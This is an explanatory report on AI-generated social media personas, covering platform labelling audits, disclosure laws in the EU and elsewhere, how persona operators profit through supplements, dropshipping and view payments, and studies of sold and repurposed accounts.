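The latest test dates from 21 September 2026. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) asked ten popular tools to generate a hyperrealistic person walking down a street. They posted the 17 resulting files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from empty accounts. After a day, 36 of the 59 uploads had a label. Instagram labelled 14 of its 17 this time, but the files came from different tools than Indicator's, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

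All seven uploads made with Google's Gemini got a label, but only one of seven made with the video generator Kling AI did. Emily Hart's operator made her pictures with Gemini, so Instagram would probably label unaltered copies of them today. He could avoid that by changing tools or removing the AI markers. The platforms removed most markers from posts after upload, so a video downloaded from one site may no longer have them when someone reposts it on another.

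In August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts by other people, using risk-related keywords such as "war", "flood" and "trump" and a few keywords about AI itself. Three of them annotated a random 500 by hand. Of the 400 found through the risk-related keywords, 43 were deepfakes as EU law defines them, and platforms had labelled 14 of those (33%). With so few posts, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The 33% is still well below the 61% in the upload test, probably because people who post deepfakes about wars and politicians are more likely to remove the markers.

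Platforms now add most of the labels, a change since 2025. Creators had added 42% of the labels on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok, compared with nearly all labels in the AI Forensics data from a year earlier. Labels are also easy to miss, since 40% of those on Instagram appeared only in the post's description.

### Duties to disclose in December 2026

A synthetic persona may be a deepfake under the EU's AI Act, though it isn't one in the everyday sense. The Act defines a "deep fake" as AI-made or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026, "existing" includes a subject that could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic image of an invented person appears to qualify.

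Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required anyone who uses AI to make a deep fake to disclose it, except for purely personal, non-professional use. An operator who sells subscriptions would be unlikely to qualify for that exception. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the duty is not retroactive, so a persona's pictures from before that date can stay up without a label.

The makers of AI tools must mark their output in a form that software can read. Tools already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Cooley, *EU AI Act*, 2026). That deadline has just passed, and a company that fails to mark its output now risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Marking could help platforms more than the duty on operators does, because it doesn't depend on the operator's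 honesty. None of the audits above is recent enough to show any effect.

Article 50 also requires that people be told when they are talking to an AI system. Rijo's explainer on AI influencers applies this to personas that chat with followers. It is less clear whether the requirement applies when a person sends replies that software drafted, as Hart's operator did.

A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks, and it lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do so. The Commission expects these platforms to mark deepfakes, but the law doesn't strictly require it.

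New York's narrower law covers only advertisements. Since 9 June 2026, an advertiser who knows that an ad contains a synthetic performer must disclose this conspicuously, or pay $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law covers a persona that promotes a shampoo, but probably not one that posts only about politics. At the federal level, the FTC's 2023 Endorsement Guides also cover endorsers who only appear to be individuals, so an operator must disclose that a company paid for the persona's praise, just as a human influencer must.

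Since 2021, India's advertising standards council has asked virtual influencers to tell consumers that they are not dealing with a real person. China has required visible labels and metadata on AI-made images, audio and video since September 2025.

Compliance in advertising looks poor so far. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, checked Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files as containing AI media. Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that only two disclosed it. The company benefits from finding undisclosed AI, and some of its flags will be wrong, but even if half were, the disclosure rate would be close to one in a thousand. Some of those ads were not legally required to carry a disclosure.

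Platform rules apply to far more posts than these laws do, and Instagram's have changed quickly. In May 2026, Instagram introduced a voluntary "AI creator" label and promised that it would not affect distribution, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. The September rule then required AI personas to be labelled in order to be recommended.

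On 2 December, Instagram extended that condition to single posts. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the platform no longer recommends realistic AI images and videos without a label, and that creators can ask for a review if they think it has made a mistake. The inclusion of images matters because Meta's earlier guidance did not require creators to label them, and personas such as Emily Hart mainly produced still pictures.

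The table combines these changes with the policies and test results that Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded in August and September.

| Platform | What the creator must label | What the platform checks | Test uploads labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Realistic video, audio and, since December, images; profiles of AI-made people | Meta's own AI tools, industry-standard markers | 14 of 17 |
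| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people; a clear caption, sticker or watermark is enough | TikTok's own effects, Content Credentials | 10 of 17 |
| X | Nothing; the label is optional | Not stated | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | YouTube's own tools, Content Credentials, a classifier | 5 of 8 |

Operators of hidden personas used to gain nothing by labelling their accounts and risked almost nothing if they didn't. That has changed on Instagram, but the size of the risk depends on how many unlabelled profiles the company detects, and the September rule has applied for only about three months.

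### Why there is no platform-wide number

Most published totals count posts, not accounts. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that users saw more than 330 million labelled items on Instagram in 29 days of October 2024. Constantin's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (2026) reports that Kapwing classed 59% of 10,742 TikTok videos shown to new accounts as "AI slop", meaning mass-produced, low-quality AI content. Neither figure can be converted into a number of accounts, because one operator may post twice a month and another 374 times. The figures also don't distinguish posts featuring invented people, such as a fake nurse, from other AI content, such as a cartoon cat.

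To estimate the number of personas, researchers would need a random sample of all accounts on a platform. Instead they have search results, keyword collections and trained feeds, all of which over-represent what the platform tends to recommend. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that the platforms' official research interfaces leave out AI labels, so they had to scrape the labels from the sites. They state that their rates are not platform-wide.

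Even with a random sample, someone would have to check each account. One picture can be enough to show that AI was involved, but identifying a persona means establishing that the same face recurs, that the account presents it as a person, and that no such person exists. A real woman who alters her photographs with AI would pass the first two checks. Careful coders also miss the most convincing fakes. In the 2026 audit, five posts that the annotators had marked as unclear or free of AI had a platform label.

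By 13 November 2025, 68 of the 383 accounts in the second AI Forensics study were no longer accessible. The researchers couldn't tell how many TikTok had removed and how many their owners had closed. Others returned under new names, so a second count might include the same operator twice.

The closest thing to a direct count is still The New York Times' tally of 304 pro-Trump accounts, which is a minimum for one subject on one platform. Instagram is in the best position to produce a total, because to enforce its September rule it has to decide which profiles show a person who doesn't exist. That total would leave out any personas Instagram failed to detect.

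## What operators earn from sales, advertising and platform payments

The Jessica Foster and Emily Hart accounts made their money from subscriptions. Persona operators also take commissions on other companies' products, resell cheap goods at a markup, promote brands and collect payments from platforms for views. Most published income figures come from the operators themselves or from people who sell them courses.

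### Invented healers and doctors

"Melanskia" is an AI-generated Amish woman in a white head-covering who warns more than 300,000 Instagram followers about shop-bought food. She also recommends Modern Antidote, a drink mix that costs just under $50 a jar on Amazon. Her account doesn't disclose that she is AI-generated, according to The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Josemaria Silvestrini, a 28-year-old student in Shanghai, owns the supplement. More than three dozen independent creators make the videos and post them from what look like personal accounts. The article has no sales figures, but Silvestrini says he will run a clinical study of the product as soon as he can afford one, so his profits may still be modest.

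Operators who don't own a product can earn commission on someone else's. TikTok Shop, the store inside the app, has an open affiliate plan that lets any creator promote a brand's product for a share of the sales, according to EMARKETER's *AI reshapes TikTok Shop’s affiliate playbook*. A brand that offers only commission pays nothing for videos that don't sell. TikTok allows fully AI-made product videos if they carry an on-screen disclosure and make no false claims, but some brands object to them. The appliance maker SharkNinja withholds commission from affiliates who use AI, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok Shop is filling with AI-generated product videos and avatars* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

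Reporters know most about the affiliates of Rosabella, a supplement brand. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes how one affiliate, Harry Chang from New Zealand, promoted its liver product. He copied a script from another account and changed it to suggest that people in Asia or Africa had long known the remedy. He then generated a video of a woman speaking on a stage and a second woman who points at her and tells viewers to watch. The video got 1.3 million views, and Chang titled his YouTube tutorial about it "This AI TikTok Shop Video Made Me $67,420".

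In another of his titles, he claims a profit of $51,000 a month. Luca Washenko, the brand's founder, says in a promotional video that Rosabella paid creators more than $400,000 in one month. Both men supplied their own figures, and both benefit when more people sign up to make videos. Business Insider saw somewhat better evidence, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok Shop side hustlers are losing affiliate income to AI-generated influencer videos* (2026). It was a screenshot of an affiliate profile in which one maker of AI videos had generated tens of thousands of dollars in sales. That is the value of the goods sold, and the maker keeps only the commission.

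A supplement advertisement obviously comes from the company selling the product, but a doctor or village healer appears to know about medicine and to have nothing to gain. Indicator's *AI-generated doctors are dispensing dubious health advice* describes "Dr. Valentine", an AI avatar in surgical scrubs with more than 1.3 million followers. When a woman who writes about health told a relative that his claims were nonsense, the relative replied that "this is a doctor and you're not". Chang advises affiliates to match the character to the buyer, for example by using a 50-year-old avatar to sell a product for 50-year-olds.

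Many of the Rosabella videos are advertisements with invented actors, because each uses a new character. Melanskia is a persona account in the stricter sense, because one character speaks for the whole account. Published counts often mix the two types. Ayala's *Spot the Difference* (2026) reports that the New York Times found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness personalities advertising supplements. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) reports that the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es identified 232 Facebook accounts that publish supposed health advice to 81.5 million followers. Only 84 of them (36.2%) showed AI-generated doctors, so the 81.5 million includes followers of accounts without invented doctors. The accounts sent people to outside sites that sold supplements, guides and books.

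Buyers of these products can come to harm. In February 2026, American health agencies issued recall notices for Rosabella's moringa capsules after an outbreak of drug-resistant Salmonella. One older woman with an autoimmune condition bought the capsules after seeing a misleading Facebook endorsement and said her health worsened while she was taking them, according to EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads*.

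Humann, which sells a competing beetroot product, sued Rosabella's parent company, Ambrosia Brands, the same month. It alleges that Rosabella coached creators in a private chat channel on making AI videos, many with fake doctors. Ambrosia responds that Humann has not shown that Ambrosia induced or contributed to what the creators did. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it did not use AI-generated accounts, although one of its job listings asked a video editor for ten AI videos a day.

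### Invented shopkeepers

Other operators sell goods as if the persona had made them, usually by dropshipping. A dropshipper advertises a product without stocking it, takes the customer's money, and orders the item from a cheap supplier, which ships it to the customer. The dropshipper keeps the difference between the two prices.

The Verge found dozens of TikTok accounts selling dropshipped products through AI-generated shop owners, often Black women who cried on camera and pleaded for support. Shopifreaks' *The Verge investigation finds AI-generated Black avatars selling Shein dropship products* (2026) describes "Aliyahsbuckles", which charged about $40 for belt buckles that the online retailer Shein sold for a quarter of the price. The operator would keep about $30 per buckle, before fees and refunds. The account's most popular video had 6.5 million views. If one viewer in 10,000 had bought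 a buckle, the operator would have made about $19,500, but only the operator and the shop know the real rate.

The persona gives people a reason to pay four times the price. Someone who would not pay $40 for a mass-produced buckle may do so to save a struggling woman's business. *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* describes seven accounts in which the consumer group Which? found the same approach. One account showed a young boy selling cardigans he had supposedly made. A video elsewhere showed a man selling inflatables with a similar sad story, and the website it linked to also sold the boy's cardigans. Everything Which? had previously ordered from similar shops that advertised with AI came from China, and none of it matched the pictures.

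Some sellers use anger as well as pity. Semafor's *AI fuels a social media marketing scam* (2026) describes Instagram and TikTok accounts, with hundreds of thousands of followers, that post AI-generated videos of teenagers being bullied for trying to sell Christian clothing. Links to buy the clothes appear alongside the videos, so viewers angry on a teenager's behalf can respond at once by buying something. Semafor could not establish who ran the accounts or whether the clothes ever arrived. Other online shops sold many of the same products, which suggests dropshipping. None of the videos carried an AI label.

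Indicator's *TikTok sympathy scams use racial slurs and insults to sell products* describes a similar method on @michaelpuffyweave, a month-old TikTok account. Its videos typically began with a tearful Black man or woman and a screenshot of a racist or insulting comment, then cut to a boy crocheting. The account falsely presented the lamps on sale as his work.

Sellers can also advertise with AI without creating a persona. Before Black Friday 2026, AI-made advertisements for heated robes and advent calendars that did not exist as shown got millions of views. Some falsely suggested that the fashion chain H&M stocked the robes, according to ChinaTechNews' *Fake gifts, real losses as AI ads proliferate* (2026). In an October survey, 43% of Americans said an AI-generated advertisement had duped them. The true share could be higher or lower, because people may misjudge which advertisements were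 AI-made and cannot report deceptions they never noticed. The advertisements that invoked H&M relied on its reputation, while a dropshipper using a persona has to invent someone for people to trust.

### Paid brand content

A brand can pay an operator for a persona's recommendation, or it can use AI to generate satisfied customers itself, in which case no independent operator earns anything. The Guardian found in June 2026 that brands were using such customers without telling viewers they were invented, according to PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026). Business Insider also found brands that publish hundreds of videos a month on TikTok Shop without paying creators or sending them free samples.

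In partnership ads on Facebook and Instagram, a creator posts a recommendation with a shopping link and lets the brand use the post as an advertisement. The brand pays Meta to show the post to more people, and pays the creator a contract fee or a share of the sales. When the creator is an AI persona, the ad appears to come from a person who has tried the product and chosen to recommend it.

Edwards reported in *Temu spent up to $962 million on ads* (Fortune, 2026) that the Chinese-owned marketplace Temu relies heavily on such ads. Its top creator in Britain and Europe was "Ya Lili", with 183,000 followers on Instagram and 129,000 on a Facebook page called "Must good". Temu boosted posts from these accounts, and the posts together got more than a billion views in 16 months. One was an AI-generated video of a man who can't scrub dirt off his arm until a woman arrives with a bath mitt.

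Online Risk Labs, a Czech non-profit, supplied the data and judged that 73 of Temu's top 100 creators were probably fake. Seventy-three per cent had changed their username at least once, one 15 times. Only eight had a verified identity, and 47 were based in Russia or China although their ads targeted Europe. This is good evidence that many of the accounts are not what they seem. But a renamed account may have a new owner, and the data don't show how many of the 73 present one AI-made character throughout. Temu did not respond to Fortune, and one media consultant thought the company might be "lazy, not sketchy".

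The $962 million in the headline is the upper estimate of Temu's spending on such ads in Britain and the EU, not the creators' earnings. Online Risk Labs calculated it from the number of views and average advertising prices, and two outside experts found it plausible. Edwards gives no figure for the creators' fees or commissions.

### Payments for views

TikTok also pays some creators for views through its Creator Rewards Program, so an operator can earn money without selling anything. An account needs at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days, and its videos must last more than a minute, according to Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media*.

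A persona adds much less to view payments than to shop sales. Videos of cats can earn view payments as well as videos of doctors can, and animals were common among the most-viewed accounts that AI Forensics monitored. Invented or copied experts may still be a convenient way to fill a minute of video. Science Feedback found 18 TikTok accounts with AI-generated doctors, some of them deepfakes of real physicians. Most of the accounts had several hundred thousand followers and sold nothing openly. Science Feedback had no payment records, but it suggested that the operators were building audiences to make money from later, through the rewards programme or by selling the accounts.

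TikTok limits its rewards programme to creators in eight countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany, and pays much more in some than in others. Operators elsewhere therefore pretend to be in a country where it pays well. Indicator's *TikTok's rewards program has incentivized a thriving marketplace for US accounts* describes Brazilians who teach others to do this using foreign tax numbers and software that hides their location.

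Maldita.es' *TikTok polarization industry* (2026) gives the best idea of how many operators reach the threshold. It covers 550 TikTok accounts that posted AI-generated videos of political protests. The accounts had posted over 5,800 videos with over 89 million views in total, or about 15,000 per video, according to *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026). More than 60 of them had passed 10,000 followers, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *When Polarization Pays*. Nearly nine in ten accounts therefore did not yet qualify, though their operators may have had others that did.

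### Chinese operators and their courses

Tang and Wikström, of Queensland University of Technology, interviewed Chinese operators who run AI content accounts for money. The researchers don't describe these accounts as personas, but the payments work the same way. One operator, Xiaonan, started after an internet company laid him off. He has six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each, and says TikTok paid him more than $5,500 in one July, an average of about $900 per account.

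Xiaonan gave that figure in a live tutorial with more than 1,000 viewers, and he charges for a chat group in which he shares prompts, headlines and ways around the platforms' rules. He and two partners also sell classes. He says many of the students are housewives, unemployed people and college students. Some other operators said they also drove for Uber or sold goods on the street, and a mother at home said she preferred making AI videos to delivering food because she could make them at any time on her phone.

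Several Chinese operators post abroad because the domestic short-video market is crowded. One method is to add AI narration in French, Spanish or Indonesian to a popular video from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. Operators call a set of accounts aimed at different countries an "account matrix", and some run dozens.

Teaching has become a separate business in other countries too. 404 Media's *Inside the World of TikTok Spammers* describes people selling templates, stock clips and software to beginners, with promises of $10,000 a month in passive income. LitCommerce's *How to Make Money with AI Videos as a TikTok Shop Affiliate* (2025) has "+$10,000" on its cover. Students pay whether or not the method works, so the teacher's income is safer than theirs. Teachers don't need a persona, but they do need to look successful, so every published income figure also serves as advertising. Washenko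 mentions individual creators who made more than $300,000, but he has less to gain from reporting what a typical creator made.

### What a video costs

The Chinese agency in The New York Times' investigation says it makes about 1,200 AI advertising videos a day for about $10 each, according to Ayala. Olivia Moore's 20 videos of "Janie" cost about $5 each in credits, not counting her time. LitCommerce puts the price of a clip by a human creator at $200 to $300, but that figure comes from its guide to making AI videos, so it had reason to choose a high one.

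A video breaks even after V = C / (m × r) views, where C is the cost of the video, m is what the operator earns per sale and r is the buying rate, or the share of views that lead to a sale. Suppose an AI-made video costs $10 and advertises a $50 supplement at 20% commission, so m is $10. If one view in 10,000 leads to a sale, the video breaks even at 10 / (10 × 0.0001) = 10,000 views. A human-made video that costs $250 would need 250,000 views. Both the commission and the buying rate are assumptions, and the buying rate matters most. At one sale per 1,000 views, the AI-made video would break even at 1,000 views.

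Under the first set of assumptions, most AI videos could easily lose money. Five of the ten busiest accounts in the AI Forensics study averaged fewer than 2,500 views per post, so they would spend at least $40 on videos for every $10 they earned. But one video with 1.3 million views, like Chang's, would bring in $1,300, enough to cover its own cost and that of 129 videos that sold nothing.

By the same calculation, Chang's claim of $67,420 would require about one viewer in 190 to buy if he earned $10 a sale. If the figure is instead the total value of goods sold at $50 each, about one in 960 would be enough. Both rates are possible but far higher than the one assumed here, so an operator who planned around his figure would expect to break even much sooner.

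### Why operators run several personas

When a video costs a few dollars and one success can pay for a hundred failures, an operator does better to try many characters than to perfect one. Timothy Caulfield, who studies health misinformation at the University of Alberta, told The New York Times that brands can cheaply test a huge variety of avatars until one works. Maldita.es' *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) describes an account that started with a lemon in a white coat, switched to a doctor with Asian features, and now shows "Dr. Marlon Campbell", an African American who promotes supplements.

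Operators also reuse the same face with different life stories. *Scammers seem to be using deepfake and AI-generated influencers on TikTok* (Little, 2025) describes a single account on which the same woman was variously a surgeon's wife, a former Victoria's Secret model and a doctor. All the accounts in the article disappeared from TikTok within a week of its publication. Removals give operators another reason to keep several accounts, since an operator with only one can lose the whole audience overnight, as Foster's did.

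The rewards programme instead favours fewer, larger accounts, because each account has to reach 10,000 followers by itself. An operator who relies on view payments may do better with six large accounts, like Xiaonan, than with sixty small ones. A dropshipper doesn't have to meet a follower threshold and can send viewers from any number of new accounts to the same shop.

### Why political accounts look commercial

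Platforms pay for views regardless of a video's politics, and political videos tend to get more views. In Maldita.es' investigation, protest videos did significantly better than other posts on the same accounts. The operators had no discernible political motive, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Get Paid to Polarize on TikTok*, and their accounts variously showed crowds celebrating in Venezuela, demanding freedom in Iran and marching for Palestine in London. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) reports that creators used racist AI videos to gain followers and, in some cases, money. Emily Hart's operator didn't believe her captions either. These operators use politics to attract viewers, as others use sad shopkeepers and cute animals.

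Researchers are more likely to find commercial persona accounts than political ones. A shop link leads to a seller, and sellers boast about their income on YouTube. Someone running a persona to influence an election doesn't need a shop and has good reason to keep quiet, so the documented cases probably overstate the share of personas that exist only to make money.

An account run for profit still gathers followers of one political affiliation if it posts about only one cause, whether or not the operator intends it. Maldita.es warns that the operator can then sell the account to someone who wants to reach those followers.

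## What happens to accounts after they are sold or change identity

On most platforms, outsiders struggle to connect an account with its earlier identity, but this is easier on YouTube. *Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) followed thousands of YouTube channels that their owners had put up for sale, and searched a further 1.4 million for signs of a similar change of identity. It is the best evidence on what happens to an audience after an account is sold, but most of the channels were meme pages, sports pages, film clips and the like, not synthetic personas.

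### Following a channel that changes its name

The owner of a YouTube channel can change its title and its handle (the name beginning with @), but not its channel ID, which is "UC" followed by 22 characters. A researcher who has saved the ID can find the channel later even if its name has changed.

Cuevas and colleagues got their channel IDs from Fameswap, a website where people trade YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X accounts. It works much like eBay, with bids and seller reviews. For a 3% fee, with a minimum of $50, Fameswap also holds the buyer's money in escrow until the seller hands over the account. Sellers prove that they own a channel by pasting a random string from Fameswap into its description. The researchers collected listings every day from late October 2024 to the end of March 2025. They found 4,641 YouTube channels and looked up each one about every three days.

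The researchers counted a channel as repurposed if its new handle and title had no visible connection with the old ones, and its new description didn't mention the old identity, reuse any text or link to the same pages. A change from @HealthReporter to @TheHealthReporter would not count. If the new handle were @247News, the researchers would check for overlapping topics and links before deciding. A switch in the subject of the videos supported the judgment but wasn't enough by itself.

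GPT-4o, a language model, applied this rule to the channels that had changed their handles, and the researchers checked a random tenth of its answers by hand. In the larger sample, it wrongly flagged 4.9% of the channels that had not been repurposed and missed 3.8% of those that had.

The researchers did not observe the sales, only a listing and then, typically 30 days later, a new handle, title and description. They take that delay as a rough measure of how long a sale takes, but an owner who found no buyer could also have renamed the channel and started afresh. A channel that was sold but kept its name would not count as repurposed.

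### What the channels turned into

Just over a fifth of the channels on sale (1,024) changed identity during those five months. Together they had more than 193 million subscribers.

In the first version of Cuevas and colleagues' paper, from July 2025, 404 of 1,084 repurposed channels (37%) went on to post "potentially problematic" content. In the version published at a security conference in August 2026, 545 of 1,024 repurposed channels (53%) went on to post content now described as "policy-sensitive". The percentage in the abstract is a share of these 1,024 channels, although it reads like a share of all the channels sold. As shares of all 4,641 channels on sale, the figures are about 9% and 12%.

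The figure is probably higher because the researchers added up different topics, not because the channels behaved worse than first thought. The share they labelled as political hardly changed between the two versions (21% and 22%), and neither did the share about cryptocurrency (11% and 12%).

"Policy-sensitive" only means that YouTube has rules about a topic because people often abuse it. The researchers worked from titles and descriptions, without watching the videos or checking their claims, so an honest news channel would count the same as a fabricated one. Of the 545 channels, 374 posted ideological material, which covers politics, news, health, religion and extremism. An overlapping group of 286 posted about cryptocurrency, gambling or ways to make money.

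Ordinary channels post about these subjects too, so the comparison with 2,972 channels that had not changed identity is more informative than the 53%:

| Content | Repurposed Fameswap channels | Comparison channels |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 22% | 19% |
| News | 18% | 13% |
| Health | 10% | 15% |
| Cryptocurrency | 12% | 1% |
| Gambling | 6% | 2% |
| Disclosed AI-made content | 11% | 2% |

The difference in politics is small, and it is no longer statistically significant once Cuevas and colleagues control for the channels' other features. But someone who takes over a channel is several times more likely than other YouTubers to promote cryptocurrency or gambling.

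Channels with AI-made content were also more likely to have been repurposed. In the researchers' logistic regression, AI-made content on Fameswap had a weight (β) of 1.16, which means it multiplied the odds that a channel was repurposed by e^1.16, or about 3.2. The researchers could only recognise AI content that the channel had disclosed, so the true share is probably above the 11% they found, which is only about 115 of 1,024 channels. They also did not count personas, and some AI-made content has none, such as an AI voice reading out facts over stock footage.

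One of the AI-made channels had 1.19 million subscribers when its owner listed it on Fameswap. It posted entertaining facts in videos made mostly with AI tools. It later became a news channel about Russia, Ukraine and Zelensky, with no trace of its earlier identity. The study doesn't identify the new owner or report whether the news was accurate. This is a documented case of a large audience gathered with AI content later being shown political videos. However, its subscribers had signed up for facts and had no character to feel attached to.

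The researchers found nothing sensitive in 479 of the repurposed channels. One changed from a sports page to a musician's page, and another from an entertainment page to a travel vlog. The owners of these channels may have wanted only a respectable subscriber count, which would make a musician, for example, look popular to visitors.

### How common the change is

Channels on Fameswap are for sale, so many of them predictably change. To estimate how often YouTube channels change in general, Cuevas and colleagues randomly sampled 1.4 million from a list compiled by Social Blade, an analytics site that tracks more than 68 million. They recorded each channel around New Year 2025 and again in late March.

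In between, 10,200 channels had changed their handles. After correcting for the language model's errors, the researchers estimate that about a third of these (3,384 to 3,456) had been repurposed, which is 0.24% to 0.25% of the sample. The 44 million subscribers belong to the 1,074 repurposed channels with more than 1,000 subscribers, an average of about 41,000 each.

If the same rate applied to every channel Social Blade tracks, more than 160,000 would have been repurposed in one quarter. At that rate, about 1% of channels would change identity each year, assuming few changed twice. Social Blade's list probably leans towards popular channels. The count also excludes any repurposed channel that YouTube removed before the second visit, by which time 3.3% of the sample had disappeared.

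Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer found the same practice on Twitter in an earlier study, *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (2020). They used the Internet Archive's stored 1% sample of tweets, which preserves each author's profile at the time, to compare profiles before and after a change of username. Software trained on hand-labelled examples flagged about 106,000 accounts as possibly repurposed, though the researchers advise having an expert check any flag. In their hand-labelled set, 32% of repurposed accounts had lost tweets around the change, compared with 5% of accounts that had only been renamed.

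### Whether followers stay

Cuevas and colleagues tracked the subscriber counts of repurposed channels from four weeks before each channel changed identity to twelve weeks after. The repurposed channels grew on average, often by a lot, while a control group of Fameswap channels that had kept their identity grew slightly. The researchers conclude that most subscribers don't notice the change and stay.

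Their data rule out a mass departure but not a steady one, because a subscriber count is a net figure. A channel with 100,000 subscribers that lost 20,000 of them and gained 30,000 new ones would show 10% growth. People can also stay subscribed without watching, and the researchers couldn't see whether the old subscribers watched the new videos. The comparison with the control group may exaggerate the growth, because a new owner has every reason to post, while a seller waiting for a bid may post very little.

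Followers sometimes notice when an account changes identity. In 2022, more than 22,000 people in Paraguay who had followed @InfoVacunatePy to learn where to get vaccinated found that it had become @HonorColoradoOk, an account affiliated with the ruling party. Someone had allegedly sold it. Users complained, newspapers covered the story, and the owners took the account down within days. The account had switched to party politics overnight, a year before a presidential election, which is easier to notice than a facts channel starting to cover the news.

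The case most similar to an AI-made persona predates the AI tools. Before the 2015 Turkish elections, the operator of a Twitter account posed as an attractive young woman and posted romantic quotes to collect followers, then sold the account on an underground forum when it had 40,000. The buyer deleted the old tweets, changed the picture and description, renamed the account "Oy ve Hilesi" (Vote and Fraud), and used it to attack the election-monitoring group Oy ve Ötesi (Vote and Beyond). When Elmas and colleagues checked the account again in September 2022, it still had 34,000 followers, 85% of the number at the sale.

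That is only one account, and most of its followers may never have cared about the woman. Many accounts of this type grow through follow-back schemes, in which people follow each other to raise their follower counts. Elmas and colleagues found #FF, the hashtag most used in such schemes, on 81 of 1,595 repurposed accounts but only nine of 1,385 others. People who followed an account to be followed back have little reason to leave when it turns political, or to read its posts.

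YouTube removed few of the Fameswap channels during the study. About 85% were still online after 200 days, and repurposed channels disappeared no more often than the rest. YouTube may have cut off advertising income for some of them, but outsiders can't see that.

### What an audience costs

The average listing on Fameswap was priced at $5,400 for 105,751 subscribers, or about $51 per thousand. That average probably leaves out the most extreme prices. The 25,404 listings for all platforms had a total asking price of $366.7 million, or more than $14,000 each, and 16 of the YouTube listings were priced at over $1 million. The 1,590 sales on the site with a disclosed price averaged only $731, which would buy about 14,000 subscribers at $51 per thousand. Cuevas and colleagues suspect that the larger deals are made privately.

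An even cheaper sale took place in March 2026, when someone paid $6,000 for an Instagram account with more than 390,000 followers, or about $15 per thousand. *An open market for buying and selling social media accounts* (Wright, 2026), a Financial Times article that Al Bayan published in Arabic, reported the sale. Earlier research found a similar price for bulk fake subscribers, $16.52 per thousand. The followers may have been real but cheap, or the buyer may have doubted that they were real.

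Buyers have reason to doubt the follower counts that sellers state. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, collected 38,253 listings from 11 markets between February and June 2024. The sellers asked for a total of $64 million, of which $38 million came from 345 listings priced above $20,000. About 40% of the listings stated a follower count, and 30% linked to the account, so the researchers could look up its actual follower count.

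| Platform | Median asking price | Median followers stated by sellers | Median followers on linked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $14 | 76,050 | 27,669 |
| Instagram | $298 | 26,998 | 8,362 |
| TikTok | $755 | 20,807 | 1 |
| X | $17 | 3,077 | 2,752 |
| YouTube | $759 | 25,700 | 8,460 |

The last two columns describe different sets of accounts, so the gap between them suggests exaggeration but doesn't prove it. Still, at least half of the linked TikTok accounts had one follower or none, fewer than a buyer would expect from the listings.

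Beluri and colleagues also sorted the linked accounts' posts by topic, read samples from each group, and classed about a third of the accounts (3,769 of 11,457) as having posted scams. Their scam category is broad, since it includes requests for likes and motivational greetings, and some of the posts may date from before a sale. Cryptocurrency promotion was the largest type. It was later also among the changes that most distinguished repurposed channels on YouTube.

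People also sell TikTok accounts in chat groups, although TikTok's terms forbid it. *How much does a TikTok account cost?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) analyses one WhatsApp group in which sellers offered more than 2,000 accounts in five months, for between 95 cents and $235. Most were in Brazil or the United States. Sellers call them "pre-heated" and promise they are ready to earn money. A buyer may want only admission to TikTok's Creator Rewards Program and not care what the followers like. But some of the accounts had grown by posting about health, news, politics or religion, so a buyer with a cause could choose one whose followers already agreed with it. Mantzarlis couldn't establish how many of the accounts sold.

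Buyers also take on the risks of an account's past. Sellers offer "aged" TikTok advertising accounts as a way to avoid the checks on new ones, but many come from stolen identities or payment details, according to Malwarebytes' *Buying TikTok views or followers?* (2026). If TikTok finds out, the buyer loses the account and any money in it.

### What an empty account costs

An account with no followers costs almost nothing. Platforms try to limit fake accounts by texting a code to a phone number when somebody signs up. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for customers and charge for each one. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at Cambridge built an index that tracks these prices daily for more than 500 platforms in every country.

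Between July 2024 and July 2025, verifying an account cost 10 cents on average for Instagram or X and 11 cents for TikTok, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Prices varied more by country than by platform. The average across platforms was $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification, but 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain. The codes did not always work. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

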